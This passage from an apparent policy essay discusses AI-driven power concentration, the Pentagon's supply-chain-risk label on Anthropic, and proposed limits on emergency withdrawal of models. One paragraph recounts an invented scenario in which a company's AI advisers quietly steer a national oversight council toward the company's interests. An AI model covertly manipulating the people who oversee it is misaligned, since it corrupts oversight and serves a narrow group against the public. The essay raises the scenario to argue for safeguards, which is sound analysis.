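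Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, include seizing control of AI systems through policy, force or coercion among the ways a small group could suddenly gain power. They describe the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a warning shot. In September a federal appeals court declined to block the Pentagon from labelling the company a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court declines to block Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic* (2026). Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. The case shows how a government can use a formal label against one developer, although the label isn't a judgement about how much authority people have delegated to Claude.

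Governments can also favour particular users. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" program that gives some companies access to the most advanced models before the public. A regulator that could decide which firms' agents keep running in an emergency could similarly favour some firms over their competitors.

The danger can also come from the developer. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines an American council that oversees all advanced AI development. One company holds three of its nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Over several years, the company's models quietly steer the council towards the company's interests. The scenario is invented and assumes much more powerful AI, but it suggests that a regulator today shouldn't use a model to check that same model's reports.

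These dangers are a reason to limit the overseer's powers, but they don't show that leaving developers alone would be safer. A developer can already halt or change every copy it hosts, and without oversight it may do so with little outside scrutiny. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration helps to separate modest powers from dangerous ones. Concentration is extreme, by their definition, when a small group uses AI to gain power, the group severely disempowers most people, and those people can't reverse it. A government could do little of this with a duty to stage updates, but much more with an unlimited power to withdraw models.

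Britain's regime has some useful protections. The Treasury must consult a supplier before designating it, must publish every designation and can remove one. A regime for AI models would need stronger protections if it included emergency withdrawal. One body could collect the totals while another held the power to stop a model. Designations could expire unless the regulator renewed them with published reasons. An emergency withdrawal could end after three days unless a court extended it. With its June 12 order, the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's models out of use until July 1 on its own authority. Under a three-day limit, it would have had to justify the order to a judge by June 15.
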